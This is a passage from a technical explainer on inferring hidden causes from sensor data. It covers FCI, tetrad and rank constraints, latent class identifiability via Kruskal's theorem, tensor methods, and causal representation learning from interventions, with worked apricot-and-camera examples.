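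The double-headed link therefore means that neither the camera nor the scale affects the other, and that they share a hidden cause. The agent can infer less than we know about the link between A and B. It can rule out the camera's report causing the picture, but the picture might cause the report, or another hidden variable might cause both. In an example from Colombo and colleagues, the true graph is A ← L₁ → B ← L₂ → C, with both L's hidden. An algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that there are no hidden common causes, returns A → B ← C, which wrongly makes A and C causes of B.

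FCI can also find definite causes. Suppose the agent reads a log of the camera's reports. The log and the picture (A) are dependent but become independent given the report (B), so B can't be a collider between them. The link from A already has an arrowhead at B, so a second arrowhead there, on the link to the log, would make B a collider. The log link must therefore have a tail at B. The agent can conclude from passive observation alone that the report causes the log entry.

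*Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) reports that FCI's original rules could find every arrowhead but not every tail, and that six later rules find the remaining tails. Given perfect independence information, FCI with these added rules finds every edge mark that the independences determine. Each remaining circle is a tail in some model that fits the independences and an arrowhead in another.

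The output still contains very little information about the hidden variables. B ↔ C doesn't show whether the camera and the scale share one hidden cause or many, how often the hidden cause is present, or whether it is present now. Infinitely many graphs with hidden variables produce the same output. As *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) points out, FCI and its variants mainly describe relations among observed variables and do not, in general, identify the hidden ones or the relations between them.

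FCI's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, although Spirtes, Meek and Richardson report that it can often handle up to 100 variables in simulated data if the true graph has few links. Step 3 is usually the slowest. A set of 30 candidate variables has more than a billion subsets, and Colombo and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every subset of a larger set. Their faster variant, RFCI, avoids these tests. It sometimes keeps a link that FCI would delete, but its arrowheads and tails are correct given enough data.

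With limited data, a test in step 1 can miss a weak dependence, and the algorithm then deletes a real link. This error can create a false collider in step 2 and wrong arrowheads in later steps. Dependences weak enough to nearly violate faithfulness are therefore a practical problem.

### When every sensor depends on every other

An agent may have no variables like the picture and the thumb. Suppose it has four sensors that all respond to one hidden variable, H, and have nothing else in common. Every pair of sensors is dependent, and conditioning on the other sensors doesn't change this, because only H would block the paths. FCI therefore removes no links and returns all six with circles at both ends. It would return the same graph if there were no hidden variable and the sensors all affected one another directly.

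The *strengths* of the dependences contain information that independence tests ignore. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, illustrates this with a linear model in which each sensor's reading is

Xᵢ = λᵢH + εᵢ.

The loading λᵢ measures how strongly sensor i responds to H, and εᵢ is noise that is independent of H and of the noise in the other sensors. The covariance of two readings, which measures how far they vary together, comes entirely from H:

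cᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ · Var(H).

Now split the four sensors into two pairs and multiply the covariances of the pairs. However we split them, each loading appears exactly once in the product, so all three products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄ · Var(H)²:

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃.

These equalities are called tetrad constraints. For example, if H and every sensor have a variance of 1 and the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the products are 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56, which all equal 0.3024. Six arbitrary covariances would generally not satisfy these constraints.

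The products would also match without a hidden variable if sensor 1 caused the other three. In that case, the other three would become independent once we adjusted for sensor 1, which an independence test would detect. But in the example, sensors 2 and 3 still have a covariance of 0.56 − 0.72 × 0.63, or about 0.11, after a linear adjustment for sensor 1. To infer a hidden variable, an agent needs both the matching products and the lack of independences.

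The linear model is less restrictive when the hidden variable has only two values. A straight line can pass through any two points, so the average reading of any sensor is a linear function of whether there is an apricot. Four sensors that are independent given E therefore satisfy the tetrad constraints exactly, even if each reports only 0 or 1.

### Sorting sensors into clusters

Real sensors rarely all measure the same thing, so an agent also needs to find out which ones do. Checking which of the products are equal helps. The table uses the same loadings throughout, and where there are two hidden variables, their correlation is 0.5.

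| What the sensors measure | c₁₂c₃₄ | c₁₃c₂₄ | c₁₄c₂₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four measure one hidden variable | 0.3024 | 0.3024 | 0.3024 |
| The same, but something else adds 0.1 to the covariance of 1 and 2 | 0.3444 | 0.3024 | 0.3024 |
| 1, 2 and 3 measure one hidden variable, 4 measures another | 0.1512 | 0.1512 | 0.1512 |
| 1 and 2 measure one hidden variable, 3 and 4 measure another | 0.3024 | 0.0756 | 0.0756 |

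Three sensors that measure the same hidden variable pass the test even when the fourth measures something else. An algorithm can therefore take three sensors and try every other sensor as the fourth. If the products match each time, the three are a plausible cluster. Three sensors drawn from two different clusters will fail once the fourth sensor is one that makes it two from each cluster.

The method needs pure sensors, meaning that each shares only one hidden cause with the others and none affects another. The apricot camera is a pure measure of E as long as no other sensor responds to pictures. With two such cameras, each picture would set off both, and the products would behave as in the table's second row. In both that row and the last, only the second and third products match, so four sensors alone may not show whether two of them share an extra disturbance or whether there are two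 hidden variables.

Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006), in *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*, developed a procedure that finds separate groups of sensors, where the sensors in each group are independent of one another given a single hidden cause. It then gives information about the causal relations between those hidden causes, which FCI's output leaves out. They prove that the procedure converges on the right answer as the data grow, if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold, all dependences are linear, and no observed variable causes a hidden one. The last assumption is reasonable for an agent that only watches, but it fails for a robot that removes an apricot whenever its camera reports one, because the report then affects what is on the plate.

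The Tetrad software package includes a version of the method. According to Tetrad's *BPC* manual page, this version needs fairly large samples and discards any hidden variable with fewer than three sensors, even if the variable is real.

Small samples can miss a shared disturbance. With the loadings above, if the readings are normally distributed and the constraint holds, the estimated difference between the first two products has a standard error of about 0.54 divided by the square root of the number of readings. With 100 readings, the standard error is 0.054, which is larger than the 0.042 difference created by the shared disturbance in the second row of the table. Detecting that disturbance four times out of five with a conventional 5% test takes about 1,400 readings.

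The number of tests is also a problem. Twenty sensors can be grouped into fours in 4,845 ways, and each group has three equalities to check. If all twenty measured the same hidden variable, tests at the 5% level would still wrongly reject over 700 of the equalities on average. A clustering algorithm therefore can't discard a sensor whenever one test fails.

### From tetrads to ranks

Tetrad constraints are the simplest case of a more general rule. Put the covariances of sensors 1 and 2 with sensors 3 and 4 into a small matrix:

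| | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Sensor 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The first row is 1.125 times the second, so the matrix has rank 1. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be built by scaling and adding the others. In a linear model, if all the dependence between two groups of sensors passes through k hidden variables, the matrix of covariances between the groups has rank at most k. A rank of 2 therefore shows that one hidden variable isn't enough. With at least three sensors in each group, an agent can also test whether two are enough. FCI's double-headed arrows don't indicate how many hidden variables are needed.

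Rank constraints can also reveal hidden causes of hidden causes. Suppose a building has four rooms with several thermometers in each. Each room's true temperature is a hidden variable that affects its thermometers, and the outdoor temperature, which no instrument measures, is a hidden variable that affects all four rooms. An algorithm can sort the thermometers by room, then take one from each room and check the tetrad constraints again. If they hold, a single hidden variable can account for the dependence between the rooms.

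In 2022, Huang and colleagues developed a method for such hierarchies based on rank tests. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) describes its requirements. Every hidden variable must belong to a "latent atomic cover", the smallest structure that rank constraints can identify, and no three variables may all be directly linked to one another. A further condition limits how groups of hidden variables can share children. Under these conditions, the method recovers an equivalence class of graphs. The requirements allow hidden variables with no sensors of their own, such as the outdoor temperature, which simpler measurement models exclude.

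Recent work has relaxed other restrictions. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) shows that ranks remain informative under selection bias, even though the selected data generally don't follow a linear model when the full data do. It gives a graphical criterion for interpreting the ranks and proves that the model with one hidden factor is still identifiable. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* extends the approach to nonlinear models, using the rank of a matrix of second derivatives.

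Ni also describes a 2026 result by Dai and colleagues for linear models with non-Gaussian noise. It allows feedback loops and places no restriction on how the hidden variables are connected. It characterises exactly which graphs can generate the same set of distributions and gives a procedure for recovering that class, which may contain several graphs. The guarantee assumes that an earlier stage of the analysis separates the independent noise sources perfectly.

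Covariances do not fully determine the hidden variables and their loadings. Doubling H and halving every loading leaves all the covariances unchanged, but this only changes the units of H. The ambiguity is more serious with two or more hidden variables. One can often replace them with mixtures of themselves, a change called a rotation, and adjust the loadings so that every covariance stays the same. Ni points out that this can change which loadings are zero, and so which sensors appear to measure which hidden variable. Restrictions such as pure sensors rule out these alternatives.

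The rank can also differ from the number of hidden variables. Suppose a plate is empty, holds an apricot or holds a melon, and the agent has two colour sensors that respond mainly to apricots and two scales that respond mainly to melons. A single hidden variable with three values, the plate's contents, causes all four readings. But the covariances of one colour sensor and one scale with the other two sensors will usually form a matrix of rank 2, which would indicate two hidden variables in a linear analysis. For discrete variables like this one, Ni points to methods by Chen and colleagues that use the joint probabilities of several sensors, because covariances discard some of the relevant information.

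## Recovering a hidden variable's distribution from several sensors

After an agent works out that its sensors share a hidden cause, it still doesn't know how often the cause is present or how reliably each sensor responds to it. It needs to know both to apply Bayes' rule to a new reading. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. Under the right conditions, the readings alone are enough to estimate both quantities.

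Suppose a hidden variable has two values, such as apricot or no apricot on the plate, and several sensors each report 0 or 1, independently of one another given the hidden variable. The frequency of apricots, p, is one unknown. Each sensor adds two more: its hit rate, the probability that it reports 1 when there is an apricot, and its false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports 1 when there isn't. The readings of n sensors can combine in 2ⁿ ways, and the frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so the agent can observe 2ⁿ − 1 independent quantities.

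| Sensors | Observable quantities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

The apricot network had a sixth unknown, the frequency of pictures. Here pictures only add to the camera's false-alarm rate, but the remaining five unknowns are still too many for two sensors. With three sensors, the number of unknowns equals the number of independent frequencies in the data. *Identification of discrete concentration graph models with one hidden binary variable* (2010) proves that, when every sensor depends on the hidden variable, three or more sensors are enough to determine all the unknowns, apart from an exchange of labels, and two never are.

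### Solving for three sensors

Suppose the agent has two cameras and a scale, each with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate for detecting an apricot. A sensor's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, d, measures how much the sensor responds to an apricot.

| Sensor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First camera | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2. Second camera | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3. Scale | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

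Apricots are present with probability p = 0.3. The agent knows none of these numbers, but it can measure how often each sensor responds (0.34, 0.38 and 0.42) and how the sensors vary together, both in pairs and all three at once.

When there is an apricot, sensor i's average reading is (1 − p)dᵢ above its overall average. When there isn't, it is pdᵢ below. Because the sensors are independent given the hidden variable, the average product of two sensors' deviations in each state is the product of these shifts. Averaging over the two states gives the covariance:

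cᵢⱼ = p(1 − p)² dᵢdⱼ + (1 − p)p² dᵢdⱼ = p(1 − p) dᵢdⱼ.

The same step with three sensors gives the third central moment, the average product of all three deviations:

t = p(1 − p)³ d₁d₂d₃ − (1 − p)p³ d₁d₂d₃ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) d₁d₂d₃.

In the example the covariances are c₁₂ = 0.1008, c₁₃ = 0.0672 and c₂₃ = 0.0504, and t is 0.016128. To recover p, we square the third moment and divide by the product of the covariances, which cancels every d:

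t² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2p)² / p(1 − p) = 1 / p(1 − p) − 4.

The left side is about 0.762, so p(1 − p) is 1/4.762, or 0.21. This quadratic equation has two solutions, p = 0.3 and p = 0.7. The covariances then give the size of each d. For example, d₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / (c₂₃ · 0.21) = 0.64, so d₁ is 0.8 or −0.8. The signs have to agree with the covariances and with t, so all three are positive if p is 0.3 and negative if p is 0.7. Each sensor's false-alarm rate is its average reading minus pdᵢ. *Tree cumulants and the geometry of binary tree models* (Zwiernik and Smith, 2010) gives an equivalent formula and extends it to trees with many hidden variables.

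| | p | Hit rates | False-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0.3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Second solution | 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |

This is the exchange of labels described in the first section, an ambiguity statisticians call label swapping. In the second solution, the hidden variable is 1 when the plate has *no* apricot on it.

At p = 0.5 the third moment is zero, but the formula correctly gives 0.5 as the only possible frequency, and the covariances still give the size of every d. There are still two solutions, but they now have the same frequency, so knowing how common apricots are doesn't help to choose between them.

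If the scale has d = 0, meaning it responds equally often with and without an apricot, then c₁₃, c₂₃ and t are all zero. Only c₁₂ is left to determine p, d₁ and d₂, and infinitely many combinations fit, as they would if the agent had only two sensors.

### How many readings it takes

The formula gives p exactly only when the averages are exact. With n independent readings from the example, the estimate of p has a standard error of about 1.17/√n. If somebody looked at the plate each time and counted apricots, the standard error would be 0.46/√n. Without these direct observations, the same precision therefore takes about 6.5 times as many readings.

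The number of readings the agent needs rises steeply as its sensors get worse, because the third moment contains the product of all three differences. If the hit rates fell to 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 and the false-alarm rates rose to 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, each difference d would halve and t would shrink to an eighth of its size. The agent would then need nearly 80 times as many readings.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, apply the same algebra to classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Each classifier acts as a sensor, and the correct category is the hidden variable. They prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as with labels, and choose between the two solutions by assuming that most of the classifiers do better than chance. If the frequency of the categories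 is known, the averages and covariances are enough without the third moment.

They tested the method on 19,000 recorded events, each either a gamma ray or background noise. They trained ten classifiers on 200 events each, estimated the classifiers' accuracies without using any further labels, and weighted their votes accordingly. Over 30 repetitions, the weighted vote clearly beat a simple majority and was on average about 2% more accurate than an earlier method that needs no labels. The method assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent, which was not exactly true here, so it tolerates some violation of that assumption. But this test measured the accuracy of the combined vote, which can be high even if the estimated accuracies of the individual classifiers are somewhat wrong.

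### Hidden variables with more than two values

When the hidden variable can take three or more values, the data may not determine the unknowns even if there are more observable quantities than unknowns. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) discusses an example from the statistician Leo Goodman, with a three-valued hidden variable and four two-valued sensors. This model has 14 unknowns and 15 observable quantities, but the distributions it can produce form a set with only 13 dimensions. Infinitely many settings of the unknowns therefore give the same distribution of readings.

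A theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s gives a better test. It concerns three sensors, each with any number of possible readings, and a hidden variable with r values. For each sensor, write a table with one row per hidden value, where the row contains the probabilities of the sensor's readings given that value. The table's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If every hidden value has positive probability and

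I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

the three sensors' joint distribution fixes all the unknowns up to a relabelling of the hidden values.

The apricot example fits this rule. With r = 2, the ranks must add up to at least 6. A sensor's two rows are independent whenever its hit rate and false-alarm rate differ, so three working sensors have rank 2 each, for a total of 6. If one sensor is useless, its two rows are identical and its rank is 1, so the total is only 5.

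If the plate can be empty, hold an apricot or hold a melon, the ranks must add up to 8. A sensor with two readings has a rank of at most 2, so three of them reach only 6. Allman and colleagues solve this by treating a group of sensors as one. A pair of yes-or-no sensors has four possible readings and can have a rank of 3, so five sensors grouped as two, two and one can reach 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no sensors are enough for a hidden variable with r values, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 21 are enough for one with 1,000 values.

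This last result is *generic*, which means that it can fail for exceptional settings of the unknowns, but these have zero volume among all possible settings. A setting picked at random would almost never be exceptional. For example, the result fails if every sensor responds to a peach exactly as it does to a nectarine. The data then determine how often the plate holds one or the other, but not how often it holds each. An agent's designers shouldn't rely too much on the zero volume, since nobody picks the world's fruit or a robot's sensors at random. Settings close to an exceptional one also require much more data, as the weak sensors above showed.

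Allman and colleagues also assume that the number of hidden values is known. If the agent assumes two values when there are three, the distribution it recovers will not be that of the actual hidden variable.

### One sensor read several times

An agent with only one camera can use readings from different times in place of extra sensors. The earlier model of an apricot that comes and goes, with one camera reading per step, is a hidden Markov model. The previous, present and next readings are independent given the present state, so they can serve as the three sensors in Kruskal's theorem.

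With the rates used there, the previous and next readings are slightly weaker sensors of the present state than the present reading. Each has a hit rate of 0.908 instead of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.155 instead of 0.113. All three readings have a d well above zero, so the frequencies of three-reading sequences determine the camera's rates and the probabilities of change, up to a swap of labels.

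Allman and colleagues show that 2k + 1 consecutive readings are generically enough for a model with r hidden states and κ possible readings if the binomial coefficient C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) is at least r. For four hidden states, seven readings are enough with a yes-or-no sensor, and three are enough with a sensor that has four possible readings. *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses* (2025) proves a stronger result for a more structured model, in which three consecutive time points determine the unknowns up to a swap of labels.

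The argument works only if the state persists to some extent, because otherwise neighbouring readings would carry no information about the present state. The camera's mistakes must also be independent from one step to the next, which they are not if someone has taped a picture to the lens.

### Computing the answer

With larger tables there is no simple formula like the one for p. The most common method, expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess and improves it step by step, but it can settle on a poor answer. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, describe an alternative that comes with guarantees. A tensor here is a table with three dimensions instead of two. If hidden value i has probability wᵢ, and the vector μᵢ lists the probabilities of a sensor's readings given that value, then the tables of joint probabilities for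 two and for three sensors are

M₂ = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ ⊗ μᵢ and M₃ = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ ⊗ μᵢ ⊗ μᵢ,

where ⊗ means forming every product of one entry from each vector. These formulas assume that all the sensors have the same rates. When they don't, the method first uses the pairwise tables to convert two of the sensors to the scale of the third. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Estimate M₂ and M₃ from the readings.
2. Find a linear transformation that turns M₂ into the identity matrix. The same transformation makes the vectors √wᵢ μᵢ perpendicular to one another and gives each a length of 1.
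3. Apply the transformation to M₃.
4. Pick a random vector, multiply the transformed M₃ by it twice, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. The vector converges on one of the perpendicular vectors, and the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step.
5. Read off the scaling factor for that vector, which is 1/√wᵢ. In the apricot example the two factors are 1.83 and 1.20, which give back 0.3 and 0.7. Undo the transformation to get μᵢ.
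6. Subtract this component from the tensor and return to step 4 for the next.

Real data give only an estimate of M₃. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that if the error is small enough and the algorithm tries enough random starting points, the errors in its answers stay proportional to the error in the transformed tensor. The vectors μᵢ must be linearly independent, so a sensor needs at least as many possible readings as the hidden variable has values. Kruskal's theorem sometimes permits more hidden values than readings, but it doesn't provide a procedure for finding them.

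The third-order table M₃ is essential because the pairwise table is the identity matrix after step 2, and any set of perpendicular unit vectors reproduces it equally well. This is the rotation problem that the previous section described for linear models, and only M₃ singles out the right set. When the hidden variables and the noise are Gaussian, M₃ adds no information, because the means and covariances already determine the whole distribution. For example, if two hidden variables are independent and Gaussian with equal variances, their sum and difference are also independent and Gaussian, so a learner can't tell from the data which pair is the original. If the hidden variables are instead two coin tosses scored as 1 and −1, their sum is zero exactly when their difference isn't. The sum and difference are therefore dependent, and a learner looking for independent causes can reject them.

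### Two cameras fooled by the same picture

The formulas above assume that the sensors make their mistakes independently. Suppose each camera's false-alarm rate stays the same, but one picture often causes false alarms in both. When there is no apricot, both cameras report one 7% of the time, instead of the 2% implied by independence. The covariance of the cameras rises from 0.1008 to 0.1358, and the third moment falls from 0.016128 to 0.011928. An agent that still applies the formulas gets the following results.

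| | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of apricots | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| First camera's false-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Second camera's false-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Scale's hit rate | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The agent's model overestimates the accuracy of the two cameras because they agree with each other, and underestimates the accuracy of the scale because it disagrees with them. In effect, the recovered variable shifts from the presence of an apricot towards whatever sets off both cameras. This matters most when the cameras report an apricot and the scale registers nothing. The true probability of an apricot is then 0.65, but the model gives 0.99.

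The recovered values reproduce all seven observable quantities exactly, so the agent could not tell from the data that the model was wrong. With four sensors, there are six more observable quantities than unknowns, so the agent can check whether the model fits, for instance by testing the tetrad constraints.

In medical testing, ignoring dependence between tests can bias the estimates of both their accuracy and the frequency of the disease, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. Two tests that measure the same substance in the blood are a typical example of such dependence. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* surveys models that add terms for it. Each added term is another unknown, and *Prior Precision, Prior Accuracy, and the Estimation of Disease Prevalence* points out that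 researchers then need more tests or more populations.

Kruskal's theorem explains why data from a second population can help. Suppose an agent has two sensors in each of two rooms, and apricots are more common in one room than in the other. If the sensors work the same way in both rooms, knowing the room helps the agent predict the readings only by helping it predict whether an apricot is present, so the agent can treat the room as a third sensor.

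### Several hidden causes that affect one another

An environment usually has several hidden causes, some of which influence others. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, study K binary hidden variables, connected by an acyclic causal graph, and a larger number of sensors. Each sensor responds to some of the hidden variables and is independent of the other sensors given all the hidden variables. The readings may be binary, counts or continuous. The result is generic and uses observations of a single environment, without interventions.

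The proof first treats the K binary hidden variables as one variable with 2ᴷ values, one for each combination. An argument like Kruskal's then determines the probability of each combination and how the sensors respond to it, but not which combination is which. Three hidden variables have 8 combinations, which can be labelled in 40,320 ways. Most of these labellings would mix up the variables, so what looked like "apricot present" might actually be a mixture of several conditions.

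The remaining steps use the pattern of which hidden variables affect which sensors. Zhang and colleagues require that no hidden variable's set of sensors contain another's. This condition leaves only the 48 labellings that rename whole variables or swap a variable's two values. They also assume that each sensor's response is stronger when all its causes are present than when any is missing. This rules out the swaps and leaves the 6 ways of naming three variables. Assuming faithfulness, the agent can then work out the causal graph among the hidden variables from their recovered joint distribution, although Verma and Pearl's theorem implies that the direction of some arrows may remain undetermined.

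The theorem also requires that the number of hidden variables, K, is known in advance and that there are at least 2K + 1 sensors. Two separate sets of K sensors must each contain one sensor for every hidden variable, though these sensors may also respond to other hidden variables. Each hidden variable must also affect at least one of the remaining sensors.

These conditions are milder than those of many earlier results, but the apricot network does not meet them. It has two hidden variables and only two sensors, and the theorem needs five sensors. The picture affects only the camera, which the apricot also affects, so the picture's set of sensors is a subset of the apricot's. The camera also registers an apricot just as often when either the apricot or the picture is present as when both are. Adding sensors would fix the first problem, and also the second if one of them responded to pictures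 but not to apricots. It would not fix the third, which comes from the way the camera works.

Zhang and colleagues first fit the hidden variables' joint distribution and their links to the sensors. They then draw artificial samples from the fitted distribution and run a standard causal discovery algorithm on them. They prove that this procedure finds the right class of graphs as the amount of data grows, provided the number of artificial samples grows at a suitable rate. In their tests on educational assessments and artificial images, the recovered variables corresponded closely to concepts people use in those domains.

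### What a few labelled cases add

Each of these results yields an unnamed variable, with nothing to link it to apricots. The assumption that most sensors are better than chance can determine which value is which, but someone has to supply that assumption, and it already contains information about what the sensors are for.

A person who occasionally looks at the plate can supply the same information directly. Suppose all three of the original sensors respond and the person confirms that there is an apricot. This is 36 times as likely if 1 means "apricot" as if 1 means "no apricot". A second such case raises the ratio to 1,296. The agent has already estimated the rates from thousands of unlabelled readings, so it needs only one or two labels to choose between the solutions. With more hidden values, it needs labelled cases of more kinds, but still far fewer than it would need to learn everything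 from labels.

Labelled cases can also reveal a mistake in the model, particularly if the person checks cases in which the sensors disagree. When a picture often fools both cameras, the model assigns a 99% probability to an apricot whenever the cameras report one and the scale registers nothing. If somebody checks ten such cases, three or four of the plates will typically have no apricot. If the model were correct, the chance of finding three or more such plates would be about one in ten thousand.

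## Recovering hidden variables from raw sensory data with interventions

Each sensor in the last two sections responded to one quantity, such as weight or room temperature, so the agent only had to work out which sensors shared a hidden cause. A raw camera image is harder to use because every pixel may depend on where the apricot is, how bright the lamp is and where the shadows fall, and no pixel measures any of these alone.

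Causal representation learning is the study of this problem. It assumes that the hidden variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ) follow a causal network and that the agent receives

x = g(z),

where x is the image and g is the mixing function, which turns hidden variables into pixels. The agent knows neither the hidden variables, nor the mixing function, nor the network. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe a common standard of success, component-wise identifiability. It requires each recovered variable to be an invertible function of exactly one true variable. An agent that meets it might recover the apricot's temperature in unfamiliar units and without a name, but not a blend of temperature and brightness. Block identifiability is a weaker standard, under which the agent recovers a group of variables together and may be unable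 to separate its members.

### Why watching is not enough

The simplest case is a network with no arrows, in which the hidden variables are independent. If the mixing function is linear, Gaussian variables can be rotated into other independent Gaussian variables, as the previous section showed, but non-Gaussian variables can't. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) review the theory in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* and date the proof to the 1950s. If the mixing function may be nonlinear, non-Gaussian variables are no easier to recover than Gaussian ones, because a learner can make any continuous variable Gaussian by stretching some parts of its scale and compressing others.

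*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact to construct false solutions in three steps. Suppose the apricot's position on the plate and the lamp's brightness are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

1. Replace each value with the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile.
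2. Rotate the two Gaussian variables, for example by taking their sum and their difference and dividing both by √2. The results are again independent standard Gaussians.
3. Convert each result back to the scale from 0 to 1 by its percentile.

The two new variables are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, like the originals. When the position is 0.9 and the brightness is 0.5, both new variables are 0.82. But turning the lamp up to 0.6 changes both, to 0.86 and 0.77, even though the apricot hasn't moved.

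A learner could not detect the mistake from any number of images. If f is the whole three-step transformation, the learner can pair the new variables with the mixing function that first undoes f and then applies g, which produces exactly the same images with the same frequencies. Other rotation angles give other false solutions, so there are infinitely many. The theorem covers any number of independent continuous variables, and in these solutions every new variable depends on every true one. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) credits the rotation argument to Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999.

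A construction that Darmois published in 1952 gives the learner even more freedom. Given two readings x₁ and x₂, it uses x₁ as the first hidden variable and the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁ as the second. This percentile is evenly spread from 0 to 1 whatever x₁ is, so the two variables are independent. The learner could also start from almost any smooth function of both readings instead of x₁. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction produces independent variables even if the true causes are dependent. Finding independent factors in the data is therefore no evidence that they are the true causes.

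These results concern what is possible in principle, and practical methods might still tend to find the right answer. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, each with six settings and 50 random starting points. The settings and starting point seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the true factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify these models without knowing the factors' true values. The images were mostly synthetic and their factors were independent, which should have made the task easier.

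### What a change reveals

Now suppose the agent has images from before and after somebody changes how the lamp behaves. If an image has as many independent dimensions as there are hidden variables, its probability density is

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det J(z)|,

where z is the hidden state that produced the image, and J is the matrix of derivatives of g. The last term accounts for the way g spreads out some regions of hidden states and squeezes others together. It depends only on g, so if the camera works in the same way in both conditions, it cancels when we subtract one log density from the other:

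log p′(x) − log p(x) = log p′(z) − log p(z).

Because the network's joint distribution has one factor per variable, an intervention on zⱼ alone changes only the term for zⱼ in log p(z). All the others cancel too, which leaves

log p′(x) − log p(x) = log p′(zⱼ | its parents) − log p(zⱼ | its parents).

The agent can estimate the left side from images alone. The right side involves only zⱼ and its direct causes. If nothing in the network affects the lamp, how much more common an image becomes after the change depends only on the lamp's brightness in that image.

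The false variables from the rotation fail this test because the lamp's brightness affects both of them. In a model that used them, turning one dial would change two mechanisms at once. A learner that looks for representations in which each intervention changes a single mechanism can therefore reject that model.

Hyvärinen and colleagues use the same subtraction for independent hidden variables whose distributions differ between known segments of a recording. If there are more segments than variables, and the distributions vary enough between segments, the agent can separate the variables. In the simplest models it recovers only the square of each variable, so it can't tell positive values from negative ones. Yi, Lu and colleagues show in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) that these differences in log density underlie results that had been proved separately in several fields.

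### A lamp and an apricot

A small linear example shows how an agent could use such changes. A lamp of brightness L warms an apricot to temperature T. Both are measured from their averages, and

T = L + ε,

where L and the noise ε are independent Gaussians with variance 1. An infrared camera has two pixels:

x₁ = 2L + T and x₂ = L + T.

The agent knows none of this and sees only the pixels, in three conditions.

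| Condition | Variance of x₁ | Variance of x₂ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Somebody doubles the range over which the brightness varies | 37 | 17 | 25 |
| A hotplate sets the temperature, regardless of the lamp | 5 | 2 | 3 |

For Gaussian readings, the log density is a constant minus half of a quadratic expression. The agent finds its coefficients by inverting the matrix of variances and covariances. With nobody interfering, the expression is 5x₁² − 14x₁x₂ + 10x₂². After the change to the lamp it is 4.25x₁² − 12.5x₁x₂ + 9.25x₂². The difference between them is

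0.75x₁² − 1.5x₁x₂ + 0.75x₂² = 0.75(x₁ − x₂)².

This is a perfect square, so the change involves only x₁ − x₂, which is L. It also shows that the intervention's target has no hidden causes of its own.

For the hotplate, the corresponding difference is 3x₁² − 8x₁x₂ + 5x₂². This is not a perfect square, so the hotplate's target must have a cause. The hotplate stops the lamp from affecting the temperature, so the agent can look for the combination of pixels that is uncorrelated with x₁ − x₂ in this condition. The covariance of ax₁ + bx₂ with x₁ − x₂ is 2a + b, which is zero only if b = −2a. Setting a = 1 gives x₁ − 2x₂, which equals −T. Any other nonzero multiple would also be uncorrelated with x₁ − x₂, so the agent recovers the temperature only up to scale and sign.

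The hotplate is a *perfect* intervention, meaning it removes the influence of the target's usual causes. A *soft* intervention changes the mechanism without removing that influence. Suppose a fan replaces the hotplate and halves the lamp's effect, so that T = 0.5L + ε. The agent could then replace T with D = T − 0.25L, which equals 0.75L + ε without the fan and 0.25L + ε with it. With either variable, the lamp affects one other variable and the fan changes one mechanism, so the agent can't tell whether it has found the temperature or the temperature minus a share of the brightness.

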